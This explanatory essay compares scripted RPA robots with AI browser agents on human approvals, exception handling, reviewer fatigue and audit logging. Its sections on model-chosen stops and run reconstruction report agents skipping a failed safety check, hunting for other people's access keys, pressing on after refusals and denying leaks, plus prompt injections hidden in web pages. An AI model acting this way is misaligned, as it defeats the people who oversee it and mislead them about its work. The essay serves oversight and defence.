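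A sterner warning at the start would therefore do even less for browser agents than it has for Quick Assist. It would be better to copy the automatic ending from co-browsing and have the agent sign out of a website when it finishes the task. Users can already do this by hand, and OpenAI advised people using ChatGPT agent to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions, but few will remember every time. Automatic sign-out would be a nuisance for a daily task, because the user would have to approve a new sign-in each morning, but it would add almost no work for an annual tax return.

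## Placing approvals and handling exceptions

A person approving a run has to pay attention at only one step, rather than throughout as they would if they were watching it. RPA developers can pick that step in advance because they know every step the robot will take. If a robot reads an invoice, types it into the accounting system and clicks "Post", the developer puts a checkpoint before "Post" and lets the rest run. The developer can also estimate how many reviews to expect. If 90 of last month's 2,000 invoices were above the limit for automatic payment, there will probably be about 90 to review next month.

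Under this arrangement, the robot finishes most items itself and hands the exceptions to a person. How an exception should be handled depends on why the robot couldn't finish it.

### Broken rules and broken programs

CAI's *RPA exception handling*, a consultancy's guide for developers, divides exceptions into two types. A business exception occurs when an item breaks a rule in the script, such as when a robot that may process invoices up to $2,000 receives one for $4,000, or a robot that registers new employees finds a form with no social security number. An application exception is a technical failure, such as a server crash or a web page that doesn't finish loading.

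Retrying often fixes a page that failed to load, but it can't change the amount on the $4,000 invoice. CAI therefore has the robot retry technical errors a set number of times before emailing a person a screenshot, the values it was using and the error message. When an item breaks a rule, as the invoice does, the robot logs it, notifies the people responsible for the process, and goes on to the next item.

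CAI recommends that the robot first delete temporary files, undo half-finished records and return to the starting screen. Otherwise it might type the next invoice into a form that still contains the supplier from the previous one.

Retrying can also do harm. Suppose the robot clicks "Post" and the accounting system crashes before a confirmation appears. The system may or may not have recorded the invoice, and if the robot starts again, the company may pay the supplier twice. A careful developer has the robot search for the invoice number first and post only if the number isn't there.

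A script can also fail to distinguish the two types because, as CAI points out, developers can only plan for circumstances they know about. If the accounting system starts showing a new message that a supplier is blocked, the robot has no rule for that window, so it retries until it runs out of attempts and reports a technical fault. The report may then go to an IT technician who doesn't know why finance blocked the supplier.

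### One invoice over its limit

In the simplest version, the person in charge pays the $4,000 invoice by hand, or supplies whatever was missing so that the robot can come back to it. Larger RPA platforms can also suspend a run, which means saving its data and its place in the script and continuing after somebody has answered. Suppose a company has set this up with the $2,000 limit. One invoice would go through it like this:

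1. On Monday morning the robot takes the invoice from the queue. The platform marks it as in progress, so no other robot picks it up.
2. The robot reads the amount, finds that it is over the limit, and raises a business exception. The developer put this comparison before the data entry, so there is nothing to undo in the accounting system.
3. The robot creates a task for the finance manager. The task contains a form with the supplier, the amount, the scanned invoice, the purchase order and the reason for the stop.
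4. The platform saves the run and frees the machine. The robot goes on to the next invoice.
5. On Tuesday afternoon the manager opens the form. She can approve the invoice, reject it or correct it, and add a comment.
6. She approves it. The platform records her name and the time, and puts the run back in line for a free robot.
7. That robot signs in afresh. It checks that nobody has paid the invoice by hand since Monday and that the amount is still the one she approved, and then posts it.

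Without the last check, an approval given on Tuesday could apply to something that had changed on Monday night. A suspended run doesn't occupy a machine, so fifty invoices could wait for the manager without delaying other invoices.

The approver may also be on holiday, so the developer has to set a timeout and decide what happens when it expires. A reminder might go to her deputy after two days, and after five the run might end with the invoice unpaid. An unanswered request should never count as approval, because the busiest reviewers would then approve the most. Stopping has a cost too, such as a late fee, so the unpaid invoice should go on somebody's to-do list, not just in a log.

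CAI adds that the people who handle exceptions should tell the developer which ones recur. If the landlord's rent invoice goes over the limit every month and the manager always approves it, the developer can set a higher limit for that supplier, so the manager has one less invoice to approve without thinking.

### When the model decides whether to ask

A browser agent has no script in which a developer could mark the step before "Post", so some products leave the model to judge when it needs a person. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, agents email a reviewer when they need confirmation or lack information. Microsoft warns in its preview documentation that probabilistic model behaviour triggers these requests. The agent may continue when a person would have wanted it to pause, or pause unnecessarily, and Microsoft tells customers not to rely on the requests as a fail-safe.

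If nobody answers, the run stays paused until the deadline given in the email, then stops. This is the right default because it treats silence as a refusal. But Microsoft doesn't describe any clean-up of what the agent has already entered, so somebody should check for half-finished records.

The email gives the reviewer little context. It contains the agent's question, a link to the run, a box for the answer, and standard fields naming the agent, the tool, the connection's owner and the deadline. For a confirmation, the reviewer types "Yes" or "No". To see what the agent has been doing, the reviewer has to follow the link, open a side panel that an administrator may have turned off, and find the waiting step, all of which takes much longer than typing "Yes".

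Approval requests normally go to whoever built the tool. If the person who built the invoice agent also approves its invoices, the company loses separation of duties.

Amazon's Nova Act lets developers choose where a workflow pauses for human approval. A workflow alternates between instructions in ordinary language, which the model carries out, and program code. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026), the code can call for a "human approval", and the software then shows a reviewer a screenshot with a choice such as "Approve" or "Reject". AWS suggests this for expense reports, purchases and checking data before submission. Supervisors also get a dashboard with pending requests, past decisions and performance figures.

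For the invoice, a developer could write one instruction to fill in the form, then an approval, then a second instruction to click "Post". AWS's service card for Nova Act lists a 30-minute limit on browser sessions, so the reviewer would have to answer before the session ends. If the answer didn't come until Tuesday, the developer would need code that opens a new session and finds the invoice again, much like step 7 of the robot's path.

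This checkpoint can fail because the model carries out the first instruction on its own and might click "Post" even though the developer told it only to fill in the form. The approval would then come after the payment. A prompt injection on the page could also tell the model to click "Post", and AWS says it cannot guarantee that the model will resist every injection. The developer can prevent this by running the first instruction under a login that can create drafts but can't post them.

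According to AWS, Nova Act can also escalate "unresolved scenarios" to a person without the developer's involvement. In AWS's example, an agent enters employees' applications for health benefits and sends those with missing data to the HR department. An RPA developer would call these business exceptions, but here the model has to recognise them.

Agents for consumers usually work from general instructions. *Morae* (2025), a paper on agents that pause for the user's choices, reprints a set written for a browser agent. These instructions require the model to ask for confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion, an appointment or a message, but not before intermediate steps like putting something in a shopping cart. This rule suits online shops, where nothing happens until the customer places the order, but it works less well on pages that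 save each change immediately, such as many account settings, because they have no separate last step to confirm.

Approval rules also change quickly, and have recently moved toward asking users less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (October 2026) announced that most Claude apps on its individual and team plans would stop asking users to approve each action. An automated check now allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user.

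### Fixed stops and model-chosen stops

The main argument for fixed checkpoints is the same as for approving expense claims by a fixed rule. Text on a page may influence a model's decision, but it can't change whether a $4,000 claim exceeds a $2,000 limit.

A script that meets a rule it can't satisfy hands the item over, whereas a model may look for a way around the rule to reach its goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from an internal log of incidents with its programming agent. When a safety check failed before a software release, the agent reran the release with an option that skips the check. When a login failed, it searched the computer for access keys belonging to other people or projects. An invoice agent that behaved like this might enter the $4,000 as two invoices of $2,000, which would both pass.

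The argument for letting the model choose when to stop is that nobody can list every reason for stopping. An invoice might be addressed to a sister company, or be in euros when the order was in dollars, or come from one of two suppliers with the same name. A limit on the amount would not catch these problems, but a model reading the page might. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its agents check in with the user more often as tasks become more complex, though this does not show that they ask at the right moments.

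Some products give the decision to a second model. *Magentic-UI* (2025) includes the instructions for such a check. The model sees the proposed action and the history so far, and judges, for example, whether the action is irreversible or would affect other people. It answers only "YES" or "NO", and is told to ask the user if unsure. This catches cases where the acting model is confident and wrong, but the result still depends on a model's judgment.

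Fixed rules also fail when people write them too broadly or too narrowly. Most of the 15 commercial systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask about every command or call, which produces many questions. Letting users write the rules may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who answered a prompt each time. That figure comes from an initial sample with only 16 people in the rule-writing group, and the plausible range is about 10 to 40 points.

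*Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who manage or automate business processes. The interviewees wanted agents to have freedom in low-risk work such as preparing data, and people to keep control of critical decisions, system changes and messages to outsiders. None of them had worked with such an agent yet, so their expectations are based largely on RPA.

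*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how to combine fixed rules with human approval. The system first checks each action against rules that forbid actions without exception, then against rules that allow routine ones. Any action not covered by either set of rules goes to a person. For the invoice agent, the company might forbid any change to a supplier's bank details, allow reading and drafting, and send everything else to the finance manager.

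Code outside the model should apply these rules, so that the model can ask extra questions but can't skip a compulsory one. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system with this kind of compulsory check. The system requires the user's confirmation before submitting a workflow, even if she has turned off confirmation for routine commands. It also asks before the agent writes to files outside the user's project, because some of those files control the agent's permissions, and an agent that could edit them might remove the check.

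Anthropic's automated check also stops the agent and calls in the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available, the process ends.

With a browser agent, it is harder to decide where to put such code. The agent's software could inspect each click before passing it to the browser, but it would have to recognise a payment button labelled "OK", or one with only an icon. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes using the page's underlying code to work out what a click would do. The user approves that exact action, and the software checks it again at the moment of the click, so the page can't substitute a different action after the approval.

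A company can enforce approvals more reliably in its own systems. Its accounting system, for example, can block payment of any invoice over $2,000 until a second person approves it, whether an employee, a robot or an agent entered the invoice. This check doesn't depend on the agent's software. Someone whose agent shops on other people's websites lacks this option, unless her bank asks her to confirm card payments.

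### Whether people read what they approve

All of these arrangements end with a person pressing a button, and that person can miss a mistake. In a 2012 case that involved no robot, a clerk at a German bank dozed off for a moment with a finger on the "2" key while processing a pensioner's transfer, turning 62.40 euros into 222,222,222.22 euros. A colleague responsible for checking payments approved it.

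CNNMoney's *Sleepy bank clerk's $293 million error* (2013) gives figures from the regional labour court in Hesse. That day the colleague examined 603 payments for less than 1.4 seconds each, 105 for between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and 104 for longer than 3 seconds. So she approved about three quarters of the 812 payments in a total of about 14 minutes at most.

A bank dismissed an employee after 26 years, accusing her of deliberately deceiving it about her work, according to *Tag des Schlafes* (2019) from DAHAG, a German legal advice service. The court found her mistake serious but pointed to her enormous workload that day. It ordered the bank to take her back because the bank should have warned her first.

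At 20 seconds each, 812 payments would have taken her four and a half hours, on top of her other work. A routine check in the bank's own computer system saved the money by detecting the sum after she had approved it. A program can run such checks on every payment without getting tired, and a person should probably see only the payments that pass them but still look doubtful.

People who use software agents approve about as freely. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 percent of requests to run a command or change a file; an earlier figure was 93 percent. The company took these rates from its own usage data and doesn't give the number of users. High approval rates don't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents,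 so they evidently read some of what they are shown, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on programming tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

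Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, and the testers were working in a made-up environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People guarding their own files would probably be more careful. Still, the drop over a session fits what the German bank found, and the fake environment doesn't explain why testers would guard it better at the start.

People did better in the experiment with user-written rules. In the group that only answered prompts, 34 participants each saw seven actions that went beyond the task. They approved 96 of the 238 and stopped the rest, about 60 percent, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test. Part of the gap may come from how often something was wrong. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous request, and people who rarely find a problem tend to stop looking. Real work is closer to Anthropic's setup in this respect, because most invoices are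 fine.

Many users skip approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched to a mode that approves everything. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do to the files (a few reports had both problems). According to Anthropic, users start a quarter of their interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode without permission checks.

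Most of this evidence comes from programming. Requests from a browser agent may be easier to judge, since most people understand "Pay $4,000 to Keller Paper" better than a line of code. But the number of requests would wear people down in the same way, and someone booking a holiday is less trained to be suspicious than a programmer.

An automated check doesn't remove the need for human review. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, Anthropic's check let 17 percent through. In those cases it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. It also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against its newest models with the check on, but this is almost no evidence of the check's effect, because only 0.09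 percent succeeded on average against the same models without it.

### What the reviewer has to see

A reviewer can only catch an error that shows up on the form. For the $4,000 invoice, the form might look like this:

| On the form | For this invoice | The mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The action, read from the accounting system | Post $4,000 to Keller Paper, account ending 2207 | The agent is about to do something other than what it described |
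| The reason for the stop | $2,000 over the limit | The reviewer checks the supplier when the problem is the amount |
| A source the agent didn't write | Scanned invoice and purchase order, both $4,000 | A plausible amount that is wrong |
| Related changes | Bank details unchanged since January | Steps that are harmless alone and harmful together |
| Whether and until when somebody can undo it | Until the bank collects payments at 5 p.m. | A hurried yes to something final |

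The first row matters most for a browser agent. According to *The Verifiable Action Card*, many confirmation messages are text that the model wrote or copied from the page, so an attacker who has misled the model can also mislead the reviewer. A scripted robot's form doesn't have this problem, because the developer decided which screen field appears in each part of the form. Even without an attacker, the agent's account may be wrong, as when its log listed three items in the pizza cart and there were two.

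The purchase order is included because some errors look normal. A transfer of 222 million euros to a pensioner is obviously wrong, but if the clerk had typed 624.00 instead of 62.40, the checker could have found the mistake only by looking at the payment slip.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The row on related changes addresses this. Suppose an agent follows a hidden instruction and changes the bank account on file for Keller Paper on Monday, then pays the supplier's ordinary $1,900 bill on Tuesday. The payment is under the limit and the supplier is genuine, so only somebody who sees both steps would notice that the money is going to a stranger.

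*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends showing whether an action can be undone, and using a stronger warning or an extra confirmation when it can't. But people will soon ignore the stronger warning if it appears on every request.

The form should also make clear what a refusal does. When the finance manager rejects an invoice, a scripted robot follows a branch that the developer wrote, and the invoice goes back to the supplier. One practitioner in the study refused an agent's requests several times, but the agent went on with another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. So when the finance manager rejects an invoice, the model has to be told, and code outside the model should block every payment of that invoice for the rest of the run.

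### Checking the checkers

A company can use data it mostly already has to find out whether reviewers check what they approve, starting with review times. If a careful colleague needs ten seconds to compare an invoice with its purchase order, someone who approves it after one second has not compared them. The share of such approvals is more useful than the average review time, because one form left open over lunch can raise the average enough to hide a hundred hasty approvals. A slow approval doesn't prove that the reviewer checked, since they may have been on the phone.

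It also helps to sort approval times by their order within a sitting. If they get shorter after the fortieth approval, as the results from Claude Code suggest they might, forty is a reasonable limit for one sitting.

Seeded errors are mistakes that the company plants on purpose to test whether reviewers notice them. A planted invoice might be for ten times the amount on its purchase order, or have a bank account that doesn't match the supplier's records. It has to look like the other invoices, and the software must discard it whatever the reviewer decides, so that missing it does no harm.

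The company needs quite a few planted errors to learn much about one reviewer. Someone who catches only 55 percent of errors will still catch five out of five about one time in twenty, so a perfect score on five doesn't rule out a rather poor reviewer. Catching twenty out of twenty would make a true catch rate below about 86 percent unlikely. Few companies will plant twenty errors per reviewer in a month, but they can add up results over a quarter or across a team. Misses are informative much sooner, because a reviewer who approves three out of three planted invoices is very unlikely to be catching most real errors.

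If the results are bad, the number of requests is usually the first thing to change. A type of request may not need a person if, for a year, reviewers have caught every planted error and found no real one. A type that they regularly approve without checking may need a better form or a rule in the accounting system. The German bank could give its checker's review times to a tenth of a second, so its systems must have recorded them. If somebody had looked at a few weeks of those times earlier, the bank could have reduced her workload or given her the warning that the court later said she should have had.

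## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

Suppose a supplier complains in June that a payment in April went to the wrong account. The robot ran at night, and the manager who approved the payment can't remember it among the hundreds she saw that month. Finding out what happened depends on what the software recorded at the time and whether the record still exists.

### What a robot's records contain

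RPA platforms keep several separate records. According to UiPath's *Log fields* (2026), entries in a robot's log include the time, the script's name and version, the job's identifier, the machine, and the Windows account that performed the action. When the robot finishes a transaction (one item from a queue, such as an invoice), the entry also includes the result, how long it took, and the type and reason of any exception.

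Another record describes the job as a whole. According to UiPath's *About Jobs*, it includes the job's start and end times, the machine it used, and what triggered it, such as a schedule, a new queue item or a click in UiPath Assistant. This record helps explain oddities in the log. For example, if a machine crashes mid-run, the robot restarts its jobs after it reconnects, so an auditor may find the same steps twice even though nobody started the job again.

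The audit trail covers what people did in the orchestrator itself. According to UiPath's *Audit*, it includes starting and stopping jobs, uploading scripts, and changing users' roles.

It is less clear what an auditor can learn about credentials. UiPath promises a record of who obtains them, but the orchestrator stores credentials as assets, and the audit trail's published list of asset events includes only creating, updating and deleting. To find out when a robot fetched a password, an auditor may need the log of a separate credential vault, if the company uses one.

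The default log also leaves out the values that the script passes between its steps. UiPath's *Log levels* (2025) explains that this protects sensitive data. An auditor can therefore see that the robot finished invoice 5512, but not the amount, unless the developer added it to a log message.

### Reading a short log

In the invented example below, a finance clerk called Reyes starts an attended robot that enters supplier invoices of up to $2,000 and rejects larger ones. The middle column comes from the robot's log, where every entry also records the script version (3.2), Reyes's Windows account and her office computer. The right-hand column comes from the accounting system.

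| Time | Robot's log | Accounting system's log |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Execution started | |
| 09:02:19 | Transaction started: invoice 5512 | |
| 09:02:55 | | mreyes posted invoice 5512, $1,240 |
| 09:02:58 | Transaction ended: invoice 5512, successful | |
| 09:03:01 | Transaction started: invoice 5513 | |
| 09:03:24 | Transaction ended: invoice 5513, failed, business exception, "Amount over limit" | |
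| 09:03:26 | Execution ended after 75 seconds | |
| 09:03:40 | | mreyes posted invoice 5513, $4,000 |

An auditor can learn from this that version 3.2 ran for 75 seconds under Reyes's account, took two invoices, and rejected the second because of its amount. If the company has kept version 3.2, the auditor can read the script and see exactly what it would do with each invoice.

The script itself sets the result to "Successful", which doesn't prove that the robot entered the invoice correctly. If the robot had entered invoice 5512 under the wrong supplier without any step failing, the log would contain the same line.

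In the last entry, the accounting system recorded Reyes posting the $4,000 invoice 14 seconds after the robot had finished. She most likely paid it by hand, which her job may well allow.

But the auditor is comparing times from two clocks. If the accounting system's clock runs 20 seconds fast, both postings happened during the run, and the robot may have posted an invoice that it then reported as rejected. A developer could cause this by mistake, for example by writing a script that clicks "Post" before it checks the limit. The auditor would have to check the clocks against each other and read the script before accusing anybody.

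Neither log can establish that Reyes was at her desk. A colleague could have used her computer while she was fetching coffee.

Developers can add their own fields to the log, but UiPath protects some standard fields from being overridden, including the job's identifier and the script's version. The Windows account and the machine's name are not on the protected list, so an auditor who suspects the developer should start from the job's identifier and look up the rest in the orchestrator.

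### Telling the person from the robot

The accounting system recorded "mreyes" twice, probably once for the robot and once for Reyes. The entries look the same because the robot was using her login. The rule that an attended robot must use its user's login therefore makes it harder to prove who did what. A clerk who has paid a friend's invoice can blame the robot, and a company can blame a clerk for the robot's mistake.

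The orchestrator doesn't always show who was behind a job. When a user signs in to UiPath Assistant interactively and starts a job there, the column for the job's identity shows only "N/A", according to UiPath's *About Logs* (2026). In *Orchestrator, can I see who manually started a job?*, AndersEtander, who administered a system with more than 20 users, reports being unable to see which of them had started a job from the orchestrator. Another forum member pointed to the audit page. In *State which user has started a job on Orchestrator*, a user reports that the source "manual" also covers jobs that another process started.

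An audit entry that names a user may not record a person's action. UiPath explains that when the audit trail shows "System Administrator" deactivating a trigger, the software disabled the trigger automatically.

For unattended robots, the remedy is a separate account, so that the business application records the robot's name. UiPath lists a clear audit chain among the benefits. This works best with one account per process, because when several automations share an account, the application's log doesn't show which of them acted. If a technician logs in to the robot's machine to repair it, the application records the technician's clicks as the robot's.

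An attended robot has to use its user's login, so the company needs another way to tell the robot's entries from the user's. The developer could have the robot write its job identifier into the comment field of each invoice it posts. An invoice without the comment was probably entered by hand. Reyes could type such a comment herself, but the forgery would be easy to find because the log for that job would not list the invoice. The developer could also have the robot log the invoice number when it clicks "Post", which would settle most questions about the order of events.

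Some browser agents can have identities of their own. Microsoft logs the sign-ins of agents that have an "Entra Agent ID", an account in its login system that belongs to the agent, so an auditor can tell the agent's sign-ins from the user's. This doesn't help if the agent works in the user's own signed-in browser, where websites receive only the user's cookie. As with an attended robot, a site's log then can't separate the agent's actions from the user's. The log is even less useful here because nobody knows beforehand which sites the agent will visit.

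### The Horizon case

The best-known dispute over who made the entries in an account concerned Horizon, the accounting system used in British post office branches, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied and supported. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall that appeared in Horizon, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them. Many said they did not know where the missing money had gone. Eventually, 555 subpostmasters sued.

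The Post Office had denied for years that anybody outside a branch could change its accounts. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, gave written evidence that he had done so himself and that the subpostmaster would not have known. Fujitsu replied in writing that this was impossible. Before the trial, its witnesses accepted in further statements that Roll was right about Legacy Horizon, the older version of the system.

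In the High Court's judgment in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (16 December 2019), Mr Justice Fraser called the remote insertion of transactions an important point in the history of the dispute. A branch's accounts could contain entries that nobody at the branch had made, and the subpostmaster had no way of noticing.

The judge severely criticized the Post Office's expert witness, who had told the court that subpostmasters would have seen any such change. The expert did not withdraw this opinion even after Fujitsu's own witnesses had conceded the point. He had based it largely on what Fujitsu told him, including information from a Fujitsu engineer he did not name among his sources.

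The most useful evidence about faults was in Fujitsu's support records, which described individual incidents and known errors. The subpostmasters' expert and his team reviewed about 7,500 of these documents, almost ten times as many as the other side's expert did. The two experts agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts, although the subpostmasters' expert later wanted to lower the upper figure. The records belonged to the supplier, so a subpostmaster facing an unexplained loss could not check whether other branches had reported the same fault.

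The experts also disagreed about whether an error still counts once somebody has corrected it. The Post Office's expert left out discrepancies that the Post Office later put right, even when the correction took several months. The judge responded with a hypothetical bug that leaves a branch £999.99 short until Fujitsu finds it some weeks later and the Post Office corrects the accounts. On the expert's approach, the bug would never have affected the branch, which the judge called "wholly artificial and incorrect". A record should therefore keep an error and its correction as two entries, each with its own date and author.

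The public inquiry into the affair has published emails from the months before the trial. In *Email Jonathan Gribben to Matthew Lenton, cc others re Remote access* (2019), a solicitor for the Post Office asked Fujitsu about levels of access. Lenton answered that there had always been segregation of duties, because staff with access to the infrastructure "did not have the business knowledge to inject transaction data".

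This describes only what certain staff knew, not what the system would have stopped them from doing, and a company can't check what people know by looking in a log. If their accounts allowed them to change the data, a record of their changes was the only real protection.

A company with software robots has similar staff. An administrator can log in to a robot's machine, and the vendor's support engineers may be able to as well. Each of them needs a personal login, and the record of what they did should go somewhere they can't edit it.

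The person whose name is on the entries also needs access to the evidence. In the orchestrator, only people with permission can view a folder's logs, so Reyes may be unable to read the log of a robot that posts invoices in her name. Letting her see those entries would burden the company very little, and she is the person most likely to notice one she didn't cause.

### How long the records last

People often discover a wrong payment weeks or months later, when a supplier sends a reminder or an auditor goes through the year's accounts. Most of the detailed records have gone by then, as the limits for UiPath's cloud service show:

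| Record | How long the orchestrator keeps it |
|---|---|
| Video of a failed run, on the Enterprise plan | 14 days |
| Video of a successful run, on the Enterprise plan | 7 days |
| Screenshots from a failed run | 30 days |
| Robot's log | 31 days at most |
| Audit trail | 24 months, of which the older 18 are in archives to download |

In April's case, the company could find out in June who had started the job, but not what the robot had done. In *Clarification on 30-Day Log Retention Policy Despite 180-Day Process Retention in Orchestrator*, a customer who had set job records to last 180 days complained that the logs still disappeared after 30. The customer thought the longer setting had little use without the logs, which seems fair. The remedy in UiPath's *About logs* is to export the logs regularly to the company's own storage, and somebody has to set this up before the first dispute.

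Pictures are even scarcer, because the recording feature is meant for repairing robots. According to UiPath's *Recording* (2026), it works only for unattended runs. The screenshot option covers failed jobs. By default, it takes a picture every half second for the 40 seconds before the failure, and the company can extend this to two minutes. Video is off by default and, when turned on, keeps the last three minutes.

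An error that doesn't stop the robot may therefore leave no visual record. If the robot enters a bill twice at 1:10 and finishes normally at 4:00, the job counts as successful, so the orchestrator stores no screenshots. Even with video switched on for every job, the last three minutes kept would show a different bill. UiPath advises customers to record all jobs only for a short time, to save bandwidth and storage.

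When a run waits for a person's approval and then resumes, the video shows only what happened after it resumed. For the $4,000 invoice that waited from Monday to Tuesday, the video would show the robot posting the payment but not the screen where the robot read the amount. The approval form would be the best evidence of what the manager saw, so the company should keep a copy of it with the invoice.

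### Evidence and privacy

A full recording would settle more disputes, but it would also contain everything that appeared on the screen. Zoho's co-browsing product keeps timestamps and audit logs but no recording.

This protects a customer who has just looked at her bank balance with a representative, but it helps her less in a dispute about what the representative did. Suppose she says that the representative cancelled her insurance policy by mistake, and the representative says that she clicked the button herself. They were sharing one browser session, signed in as her, so the insurer's website recorded a cancellation by the customer in either case. Co-browsing has the same attribution problem as the attended robot. If the audit log records only that she granted control at 14:05 and took it back at 14:09, nobody can determine who clicked the button.

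Co-browsing software already passes on individual clicks, so it could also log them without recording the screen. An entry such as "14:07, representative clicked 'Cancel policy'" would show who clicked the button without storing a balance, address or card number. Few disputes over who clicked a button depend on what else was on the page.

RPA logs offer a similar choice, but at the two most detailed levels, Verbose and Trace, the orchestrator records the values the script handles, including sensitive ones. A developer who switches to Verbose to track down a fault and forgets to switch back will keep logging any salaries or social security numbers the script handles.

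Developers can mark individual steps as "Private" to keep their values out of the log. According to UiPath, the setting isn't available in some kinds of project, and it doesn't cover values that developers write to the log themselves. Developers therefore need to consider what their custom messages include. In "Paid $1,240 to account ending 2207", the amount and last four digits are enough to investigate the payment. Adding the full account number would mostly help someone trying to steal from the account.

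Who can access a recording matters as much as what it contains. UiPath has separate permissions for viewing, creating and deleting recordings, and its audit covers recording activity. But the published list of audit events for recordings includes only downloads, so deletions may not be logged. A careful company would therefore not let anyone involved in the recorded work delete the recordings.

### What browser-agent platforms record

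Browser-agent platforms now record more than most RPA installations. For each run of the computer-use tool in Copilot Studio, an administrator can see a session replay and a list of actions with their type, coordinates and time. A summary also shows the instruction, the machine and its login, how often the agent asked a person for help, and which sites, programs and credentials it used.

Microsoft keeps these detailed logs for seven days by default. If the agent mishandles an invoice, the replay will be gone long before the supplier sends a reminder. Customers can choose any period up to about 64 years, or keep the logs forever, but longer retention takes up more storage capacity. A company would do better to base the period on how long its mistakes usually take to surface, which for supplier invoices is probably two or three months.

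Microsoft can also send the logs to Purview, its audit and compliance service, but somebody has to turn this on. *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, a Microsoft presentation from the tool's preview period, states that only the agent's owner can open the screenshots and messages in the agent's history. This restriction is good for privacy, but it makes the Purview logging worth turning on, because an auditor investigating the owner would otherwise have to ask the owner for the evidence.

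Administrators who worry about private data can store the detailed logs without screenshots. However, Microsoft notes that the agent's transcripts are stored separately and contain the screenshots whatever the setting. An administrator who chose "Data without screenshots" to keep medical records out of storage might not discover for a long time that the screenshots were still being kept.

Leaving out screenshots also loses more information with an agent than with a scripted robot. An auditor can look up step 14 of a script and find that it clicks the Submit button. Without screenshots, an agent's log may show only that it clicked 612 pixels from the left and 340 from the top, with no record of what was there. For agents that receive a list of buttons along with the page, logging the name of the button clicked would be a better compromise.

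Amazon's Nova Act organizes its records in four levels. A run is one execution of the whole workflow, a session is one browser, an act is one instruction in ordinary language, and a step is one cycle in which the model observes the page and takes an action. For the invoice, the reviewer could open the act "fill in the form" and go through its steps until the wrong supplier appears. This is easier than searching a video, and the reviewer can see which instruction led to the mistake.

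The platform's record has a gap when a person intervenes. Customers run the approval and takeover software themselves, so AWS tells them to keep comprehensive logs of all human interventions. Without such a log, an auditor would see a password or an amount appear in the browser session between two of the agent's steps, and the website would record it under the agent's login. At a minimum, the log needs the supervisor's name and the takeover's start and end times.

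OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT agent was designed to take no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, so the user could not have proved afterwards that she had removed a hotel charge herself.

### Reconstructing an agent's run

For a scripted robot, the script is already most of the record of a run. Given the version number and the input, a developer can run the same steps again on a test system and watch what happens. The log records which branch the robot took and where it stopped.

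A browser agent has no such script, and its steps vary from run to run. When Schulz and colleagues reran their agent, it found the medical reports it had missed the first time, so the rerun could not show what had gone wrong. A step-by-step record is often the only account of what an agent did, so companies need to keep one, whereas video of a robot is optional.

Microsoft gives a good example of how a replay helps. An agent makes an unexpected change, and the team can't tell whether it misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or met a hidden pop-up. The team can use the replay to find the step where the screen changed, and the screenshot will show whether a pop-up covered the button.

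Microsoft goes further and claims that the replay shows exactly what the agent saw, but this is true only of the images. A replay of the failed recipe searches in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment would show that the section heading was visible and that the agent did not scroll, but not why the model ignored the heading.

The same goes for the agent that puts back a private hotel charge after its user has deleted it. There are at least three explanations:

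- The model saw that the charge was missing and took this for an error.
- It was working through a list of receipts and never noticed the deletion.
- The hotel's receipt contained a prompt injection telling it to claim the full amount.

All three would produce the same clicks, but the company would respond differently to each. The first calls for a note at the handover and the second for a check of the form. The third means somebody has attacked the company.

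The agent's own text can help a little. Copilot Studio's transcript includes "reasoning messages" beside the screenshots, and one that reads "the hotel is missing, so I will add it" would make the first explanation more likely. But the model writes these messages, and models sometimes give false accounts of their own actions, as some agents in the *AgentTell* experiment did when they denied their leaks. An agent that followed an injected instruction may also have been told not to mention it.

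Keeping everything the model received is more useful than keeping only screenshots. Some agents read a page's text as well as its image, and an attacker can hide an instruction in text that doesn't show on the screen, for example in white letters on a white background. The screenshot would then look normal, and a company that stored only screenshots could replay the run without finding what caused the agent's behavior.

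With the full input, the team can test its suspicion by running the task on a test copy of the expenses site, ten times with the original receipt and ten times with the suspect sentence removed. If the agent adds the hotel in nine of the first ten runs and in none of the others, the sentence is almost certainly responsible. A single rerun would prove little, because the agent's steps vary from run to run.

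The test needs the same version of the model as the original run. In Nova Act, a developer can choose a fixed version, which AWS supports for at least a year, or "nova-act-latest", which moves to each new version automatically. With "nova-act-latest", a team testing in June might be using a different model from the one that handled the claim in April.

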